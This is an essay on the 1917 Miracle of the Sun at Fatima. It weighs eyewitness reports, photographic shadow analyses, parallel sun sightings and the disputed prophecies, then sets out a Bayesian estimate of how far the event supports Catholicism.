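In 1917 three Portuguese children, aged between seven and ten, said that the Virgin Mary was appearing to them at regular intervals. Lucia dos Santos and her cousin Jacinta Marto said they saw and heard her, while Jacinta's brother Francisco said he only saw her. They refused to take it back even under threat of torture. In July they announced that a miracle would happen on 13 October so that everyone would believe, but didn't say what it would be.

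*Fatima Pictures and Testimonials* (Dalleur 2021) gives estimates of between 30,000 and 100,000 people in the field that day, including many sceptics. At about one o'clock the rain stopped, the sun came out, and Lucia called on people to look at it. Gonçalo Garrett, a professor of mathematics, wrote that December that the sun had lost its glare and looked like the moon. In his account, its edge spun three times over eight to ten minutes, throwing off sparks like a firework wheel, and its light turned violet and then orange. Many people also thought the sun was falling on them. The journalist Avelino de Almeida, whose newspaper had mocked the pilgrims that morning, published a favourable report two days later.

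About a hundred eyewitness accounts survive, and only two or three of the witnesses say they saw nothing, according to *A Buddhist Sun Miracle?*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. People who saw nothing had less reason to write about it, so we can't infer that 97% of the crowd saw the sun spin. Some witnesses saw only part of the event. One group watched the people around them turn red and then gold but couldn't see the sun rotate. Leonor Constancio, whose car had slid into a ditch a few miles away, missed the whole thing. There are photographs of people staring upwards, but none of the sun.

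### A second light in the sky

Ethan Muse thinks that God put a second light in the sky and that people mistook it for the sun. His case starts with the three children, whom onlookers repeatedly saw go into trance-like states together. Muse knows of no case in which a delusion caused sane children to do this. In *Your Lady of Fatima*, Evan Harkness-Murphy replies that Muse hasn't ruled out a psychological and social explanation.

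The children's strange behaviour has a parallel at Medjugorje, in Bosnia, where in 1981 six children ran up a hill and fell to their knees before a figure they took to be Mary. Astral Codex Ten's *Waiting For The Miracle* recounts that they stuck to their story when the communist authorities interrogated them, and that scientists who tested them found they seemed to be in some kind of trance. The Vatican has neither confirmed nor condemned their visions, and some of the messages are awkward for Catholics, such as one that God loves all religions equally. A Catholic who rejects Medjugorje for that reason has to admit that a group of sincere children can share visions that don't come from Mary.

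Muse says that if the sun's behaviour was an illusion, it is a huge coincidence that it came on the very day Lucia had named. But the prediction brought the crowd there, and Lucia told them where to look. If expectant crowds tend to see strange things when they stare at the sun, the prediction made such sightings more likely. The children also hadn't said what the miracle would be, so a dramatic healing would have counted too. The break in the clouds was still a coincidence, but not a very big one on a day of intermittent rain.

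### Why didn't it hurt to look?

Muse's best argument on his blog, Motiva Credibilitatis, is about the sun's brightness. The midday sun is about 100,000 times too bright to look at comfortably. Cloud might have dimmed it enough, but then it shouldn't have caused the false colours and movements that come from overstimulated eyes. If it was bright enough to cause them, people should have looked away in pain. Muse also collects fifteen statements that describe the clouds, and in several of them the pale sun is in clear sky.

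Some details are hard to explain by tired eyes. José Maria Garrett, the professor's son, saw everything turn the colour of amethyst. He turned his back on the sun, covered his eyes for a while, and found the landscape still purple. Two other witnesses said they saw the colours without looking at the sun. Dalleur adds that no doctor reported eye damage afterwards, although people who watch eclipses without protection often injure their eyes.

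But the sun's brightness may have varied. Dalleur himself says that people had to look away or shield their eyes two or three times. They could have got afterimages when the sun was bright and looked at it comfortably when it was dim. Muse replies that flickering light is even more uncomfortable than steady light, which is true, though people waiting for a miracle may put up with some discomfort. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten also argues that some clouds can dim the sun heavily without blurring its edge. This would explain a sharp, pale disc, but not why some witnesses insisted that the sky around it was clear.

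The most helpful witness for the sceptic is Domingos Pinto Coelho, a Catholic lawyer who was impressed by what he saw at Fatima. Some days later he looked at the sun through broken cloud and saw "the same successions of colors, the same rotation". Muse answers that Pinto Coelho admitted to playing devil's advocate, and that another witness, Maria de Jesus Raposo, saw the sun turn on 20 October and thought it quite different from Fatima. But Muse accepts that both probably saw ordinary effects of staring at the sun. If so, the ordinary sun can appear to spin and change colour, at least to people who are thinking about Fatima. The sceptic still has to explain why it was so much more impressive the first time, and why so many people saw it together.

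### Seen from the beach

If there was a real light in the sky, people elsewhere should have seen it. Dalleur discusses witnesses from four places between 12 and 34 km away. At Alburitel, to the east, a schoolboy saw the sun become like a spinning snowball and zigzag towards the earth. A shepherd boy near Minde, to the south, saw it fall "in the direction of Fatima", which for him was opposite the midday sun. A woman in Leiria saw a red flash over the mountains, and the poet Afonso Lopes Vieira called his family to watch from his veranda by the sea. Muse has since found two reports from beaches about 120 and 160 km away, one in a letter written the next day.

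These reports would be excellent evidence if they were early, first-hand and independent, but most aren't. The boy from Minde gave his account some thirty years later, and we have the poet's story only through other people. The villagers of Alburitel had been blackening pieces of glass with candle smoke to watch the sun, so they were hardly taken by surprise. The letter about the beach is early, but its writer was at Fatima, passing on what others had seen.

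Mark Grant, a doctoral student in mathematics, points out a further problem in *A Clash of Titans*. If the light was 3 km from the crowd and looked as large as the sun, it would have been about 31 metres across. From the beaches, it would have looked no bigger than Jupiter does at night and been less than a degree above the horizon. Nobody there would have taken it for the sun, let alone seen it rotate. From Alburitel, it would have looked only about a quarter as wide as the sun and been low in the west, yet the villagers thought the sun itself was about to crush them.

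Alexander estimates that 150,000 people outside Fatima should have been able to see such a light, but we have only about half a dozen accounts from them. Muse replies that only about 40,000 people lived within 15 km of Fatima, that hills and rain blocked many views, and that nobody searched properly for distant witnesses at the time. This is a fair reply about scattered farms, but it works less well for Minde, where the shepherd said that almost everyone thought the world was ending. You'd expect somebody there to have written about it.

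### Dry clothes and faint shadows

Many people said their soaked clothes dried within minutes, which couldn't have happened naturally on a cool, damp day. Evaporating half a litre of water takes roughly 1.2 million joules, so drying one person in ten minutes would take about two kilowatts, the output of an electric heater. Either something extraordinary dried them, or they misjudged how wet they had been or how dry they became. Misjudgment seems quite possible, since nearly everyone in the photographs has an umbrella and few people would check their clothes carefully while they thought the sun was falling.

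Dalleur thinks one photograph shows the drying. A boy's trousers are dark across the hips, where his jacket would have hung, and lighter below. On Dalleur's account, heat from the light dried the exposed cloth and left the covered part wet. Grant suspects a flaw in the photograph. Muse calls that far-fetched because the dark patch follows the shape of the clothing. But when Grant pointed out shading on another boy's leg that didn't fit Dalleur's theory, Muse attributed it to a fault in developing the picture. A similar fault could also have produced the dark patch on the first boy's trousers.

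Dalleur's most striking claim is that the light in this photograph came from lower in the sky than the sun. Parallel rays seem to meet at a point in a photograph, as railway tracks do. Dalleur drew lines along several shadows to find that point, estimated where the horizon was, and tried different focal lengths for the camera. He calculated that the light was between 25° and 32° above the horizon, when the sun was at about 42°. He also calculated that a small error in the camera's tilt would shift the result by less than the error itself.

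If that's right, the crowd wasn't looking at the sun. But the shadows are very faint. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *Did photos of the 1917 Miracle of the Sun at Fatima prove...* (2025) objects that the paper marks only four of them, none on level ground, and that one lies on a hat and may be a crease. Its author couldn't fully follow the mathematics and had only low-resolution copies of the photographs, so the post doesn't refute the paper, but the calculation is still no more reliable than the shadow lines it uses.

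Grant tested the method on computer-generated scenes. It worked under a clear sky, but it placed the sun 15° to 20° from its true position when he added bright cloud. Dalleur answers that the cloud in Grant's scene blurred the shadows, whereas some shadows in the real photograph have sharp edges. Muse adds that a dozen shadows point to the same place, and that Dalleur's method was accurate to within a few tenths of a degree on pictures where the sun's position was known.

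Dalleur needs to establish a difference of 10° to 17°, but he says that software that locates light sources is often wrong by 5° to 20°, even with much better pictures than these. A careful person may do better than software, but someone else should repeat the measurement from the original plates, preferably without knowing what answer to expect. Gonçalo Garrett also wrote that the event took place near the zenith and called this "very important". That fits the midday sun better than a light well below it, though people are bad at judging heights in the sky.

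### Alexander's search for parallels

Fatima interested Alexander because he knew of no other case in which tens of thousands of people said they had seen the same impossible thing at once. In 2025 he began publishing his findings. He soon learned that Fatima wasn't unique, since crowds have reported a spinning sun in at least ten places, nearly all of them connected with apparitions of Mary. At Necedah, Wisconsin, in 1950, a priest told reporters he had seen the sun whirl clockwise and jump. At Lubbock, Texas, in 1988, two thirds of those present saw it spin, according to Scene Wiki's *Lubbock*, an index to Alexander's posts.

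A man who visited Fatima on 13 June 1920 described an event similar to the one in 1917, with people on their knees begging for forgiveness, although Brown (2026) writes in *What does an atheist do if they witness a miracle?* that it wasn't repeated there. Even Gonçalo Garrett complained in 1917 that all sorts of people were now seeing the sun spin, and that much of this was probably imagination.

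These cases show that large, untrained crowds can see the sun spin, so Fatima needn't have a unique cause. They don't explain why it happens, and a Catholic can say that Mary was responsible for several of them. Muse accepts two, at Ghiaie in Italy and Benin City in Nigeria. But in Benin City, people in one field saw the sun dance while the rest of the city of 1.5 million noticed nothing, so what they saw can't have been a bright object in the sky. Muse therefore treats it as a vision meant to commemorate Fatima. If God sometimes sends a vision instead of a light, the crowd at Fatima may have had a vision too, and a Catholic doesn't need Dalleur's argument from shadows.

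At Conyers, Georgia, another apparition site, sceptics set up a telescope with a solar filter. More than two hundred people looked through it and none saw anything unusual, according to a report quoted by a reader of Astral Codex Ten. This is good evidence that the sun itself was behaving normally. We can't infer from it what people saw without the filter, because the filter would also have removed the glare that might cause an illusion.

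People who stare at the sun as alternative medicine sometimes report that it spins and changes colour, which suggests that the effect can arise without a religious crowd. However, they stare deliberately and for a long time, whereas the pilgrims had simply looked up.

A closer match comes from fire kasina, a Buddhist practice of staring at a flame and then concentrating on the afterimage. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Fatima*, the meditation teacher Daniel Ingram says the afterimage becomes a disc that can spin, change colour and move. Sometimes a single colour spreads over everything the meditator sees, even with open eyes. Ingram can also make the disc seem to come closer. An afterimage seems to change size with the distance of the surface behind it, so one seen against a cloud could look much nearer than the sun.

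This would explain the colours, the spinning and perhaps the fall. It might also explain why some people saw Saint Joseph in or beside the sun, since expectation shapes the images that meditators see. But Ingram thinks the more advanced effects usually take eight to twelve hours of practice a day for several days. Alexander tried staring at a light bulb, as Ingram suggested, and saw nothing remotely like Fatima. Many of his readers also tried, and he judged their experiences to be perhaps 1% to 5% as dramatic as the Fatima accounts. One reader, though, reported a spinning disc after half a minute with a phone's torch. Nobody has shown that tens of thousands of beginners could all see such effects within a minute or so. Faith and excitement may speed up the effects, but that is a guess.

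Alexander's readers also reminded him of Iran, where millions of people reportedly saw Ayatollah Khomeini's face in the moon in November 1978. This shows that a rumour can change what very many people think they see. But the moon, unlike the sun, has real markings that people could see as a face.

### The crystal sun

In 2026, *Preliminary research into the Miracle of the Sun*, by Arthur T, described a better parallel. On 6 September 1998, about 20,000 Buddhists had gathered for a ceremony at the Dhammakaya temple near Bangkok when someone called out that they could see the sect's dead founder in the sky, with the sun in his belly. People then saw the sun rotate and turn pink, blue and gold, and they could look at it comfortably. One woman saw the monks' robes turn pink. A few people saw nothing unusual, including one whose eyes hurt more and more.

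The story goes back at least to the *New York Times* article *Most Serene of Sects Creates Uproar in Buddhism* (Mydans, 1999), which described a repeat of the event on 5 October 1998 and quoted a witness who said that some people saw the sun spin while others saw only a halo.

The Thai sighting is important evidence because few people in that crowd are likely to have known about Fatima. It makes it much less plausible that only Mary can make the sun spin, or that every later crowd was copying the first one. It doesn't settle why the pilgrims at Fatima saw the sun spin, because the Thai crowd had been meditating, and their practice trains them to picture a crystal ball inside the body.

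Readers of both posts noticed other differences. Nobody had announced the Thai event in advance. It took place at about half past five, when the sun was low and easier to look at. We have no reports of clothes drying or of the sun falling, and no testimony from hostile witnesses. A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggests that God was being kind to some Buddhists. A Catholic can say this, but then a spinning sun isn't much of a sign that Catholicism is true.

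Later in 2026 Alexander went to Medjugorje, where pilgrims still report seeing the sun spin, and tried to compare how often residents and pilgrims had seen it. If the sun does something unusual there, a shopkeeper who has been in town for ten years should have seen it about 520 times as often as a pilgrim who stays a week. If religious excitement causes it, the pilgrims should see it more often. Hardly anyone would talk to him. A shopkeeper of twenty years, a hotel clerk and two visiting brothers all said they had not seen it, but the sample is far too small to decide anything.

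### The messages

Muse and Dustin Crummett spent the first half of their debate on what Mary is supposed to have said, because those words tie the event to Catholicism. The plainest problem is that on 13 October 1917 Lucia said the First World War would end that day, but it went on for another thirteen months.

Muse replies that the promise was conditional. Jacinta said on 19 October that the war would end if people reformed. Lucia clearly remembered the words "the war ends today" but wasn't sure what else was said with them. Carlos Mendes, who had carried her through the crowd, recalled her saying that it would end if people did penance. Muse adds that God also makes conditional prophecies in the Bible, as in the story of Jonah. Crummett objects that leaving out the condition is a serious mistake, like telling a patient he'll recover when the doctor said he would recover if he stopped smoking.

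The documents favour Crummett. *A Clash of Titans* finds that Mendes's conditional version comes from a book published in 1948. In a 1917 letter, Mendes wrote that the Lady had assured Lucia the war would end that day. Jacinta also said so without any condition when questioned on 13 October, and a priest wrote that same evening that the children expected the troops home soon. The condition appears only after the war had failed to end. A liar would probably have picked a safer prediction, so the failed prediction suggests that the children could sincerely believe Mary had told them something false.

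The second dispute is about secrets that Mary supposedly told Lucia in 1917. Lucia made two of them public in memoirs she wrote in the early 1940s. One was a vision of hell. The other was a warning that a worse war would break out under Pope Pius XI, and that Russia would spread her errors through the world unless the pope consecrated (formally dedicated) it to Mary's Immaculate Heart. Crummett finds it suspicious that we hear of these predictions only after the events, and that they attribute the war to Russia and never mention Germany.

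Muse replies that Lucia had no permission to reveal the secrets before 1927, that several people had seen them by then, and that a bishop wrote to the pope about Russia in 1937. He adds that Soviet communism was bad enough to explain why Mary concentrated on it. But the bishop's letter promised an end to persecution in Russia, and neither it nor a letter Lucia wrote in 1930 mentioned a world war. A letter of 1936 does say that Russia would provoke wars, though we have only a copy from 1941. So Lucia was talking about Russia well before the memoirs, but we have no good early evidence that she predicted a second world war. The prediction also isn't quite right, because it says the war would begin under Pius XI, who died almost seven months before Germany invaded Poland.

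The third dispute is about the consecration of Russia, which was supposed to bring peace and the country's conversion. Popes performed consecrations in 1942, 1952, 1982, 1984 and 2022, and Lucia apparently accepted the one in 1984. Muse says the 1984 consecration didn't count because John Paul II consecrated the world rather than Russia specifically. If you ask someone to pray for you and they pray for everybody, they haven't really done what you asked. Crummett wonders why Mary would let millions of people suffer over the wording and never clear it up, even with Lucia. Pope Francis named both Russia and Ukraine in 2022, but the war between them continued.

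Muse's reply means that the promise can never be shown false, because any consecration that doesn't bring peace can be judged the wrong kind afterwards. The reply isn't dishonest, but it means the promise can no longer count as evidence for Fatima.

### Three claims about one afternoon

The event claim contains two claims. The first, that a great many people at Fatima saw the sun look pale, coloured and spinning, is about as certain as anything in 1917. The evidence for it is early, comes from hostile witnesses as well as pilgrims, and doesn't depend on any disputed calculation. The second, that a bright object hung in the sky near the sun, is far less certain. It depends on the shadows, the drying and the distant witnesses, and each of these has serious problems. This evidence has some value, and it would be odd for all three kinds to support the claim by chance, but people who already knew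 the story collected most of it and chose what to include.

The prediction and the parallels bear mainly on the cause claim. The prediction makes a supernatural cause more likely, and so does the fact that no one has reproduced the full effect in untrained people. The other sun miracles make a common cause of error more likely, because whole crowds have had this experience in very different places. The sceptic's explanation is still partly unspecified, because she can point to afterimages, moving clouds and expectation but can't say exactly how they combined.

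Mary's message bears mostly on the religion claim. McNabb and Blado argued that a message about the rosary is more likely if Catholicism is true, and their argument still has some force. The failed prophecy and the late secrets count against the religion claim, but they hardly bear on what the crowd saw. Someone could accept that God made the sun dance and still think that Lucia got his whole message wrong.

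### How people can reason well and disagree

Three inputs determine how much Fatima should support Catholicism. Suppose we know that three children have announced a miracle and that a huge crowd has come. Let g be the chance that the visions are genuine if Catholicism is true. Let q be the chance that the crowd would report something like this anyway, from any other cause, natural or supernatural. And let m compare how likely the poor record of the messages is if the visions were genuine with how likely it is if they weren't. If genuine visions would be sure to produce such reports, then:

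likelihood ratio for Catholicism = [g × m + (1 − g) × q] / q

Catholics don't think most reported apparitions are genuine, so suppose g is 1 in 10. Suppose also that the record of the messages is a tenth as likely if the visions were genuine as if they weren't, which makes m 1 in 10. A Catholic, a Protestant and an atheist could all agree on these figures, since an atheist can judge what would probably happen if Catholicism were true.

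They are less likely to agree on q. To estimate it, we'd need to know how often expectant crowds look at the sun and see nothing special, and nobody has counted. If q is 1 in 1,000, Fatima favours Catholicism by about 11 to 1. If it's 1 in 100, the ratio is about 2 to 1, and if it's 1 in 10, Fatima is no evidence for Catholicism. A Protestant may choose a higher q than an atheist because she can imagine more causes. For instance, God might have wanted to save the faith of people who had walked for days in the rain, whether or not he endorsed the children's visions.

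| | Catholicism before Fatima | q | Catholicism after Fatima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic | 80% to 95% | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 88% to over 99% |
| Protestant | 1% to 10% | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1% to 17% |
| Atheist | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 0.02% to 1% |
| Undecided person | 10% | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 17% to 55% |

These figures are only illustrations, but none of the four has made a mistake. The atheist may have to admit that Catholicism is ten times as probable as she thought, and she can still be an atheist. The four differ mostly because of their prior beliefs, so each needs good reasons for those beliefs and has to avoid counting Fatima as one of the reasons.

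The messages weaken Fatima as evidence for Catholicism but count little against Catholicism itself. If their record had been just as likely with genuine visions as without them, the ratios of 2 and 11 would have been about 11 and 101. But even if the messages proved that the visions weren't genuine, the ratio would fall only to 0.9, because Catholics don't have to believe in Fatima. On the figures in the table, a Catholic should be between about 50% and 90% sure that the visions were genuine.

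The undecided person has the most to gain from better evidence about q. Suppose new measurements of the original plates proved that the light was at 29°. Natural explanations would become very hard to believe, but q would still include other supernatural agents. Even an atheist who had put the chance of such an agent doing this at only 1 in 10,000 would find that Fatima favoured Catholicism by about 100 to 1. If she had initially given Catholicism a 1 in 1,000 chance, she would now give it about 9%, while being nearly sure that something supernatural had happened. But if someone took a few hundred excited, untrained people out under a partly cloudy sky and most of them saw the sun spin, q would be at least 1 in 10, and she could disregard Fatima.
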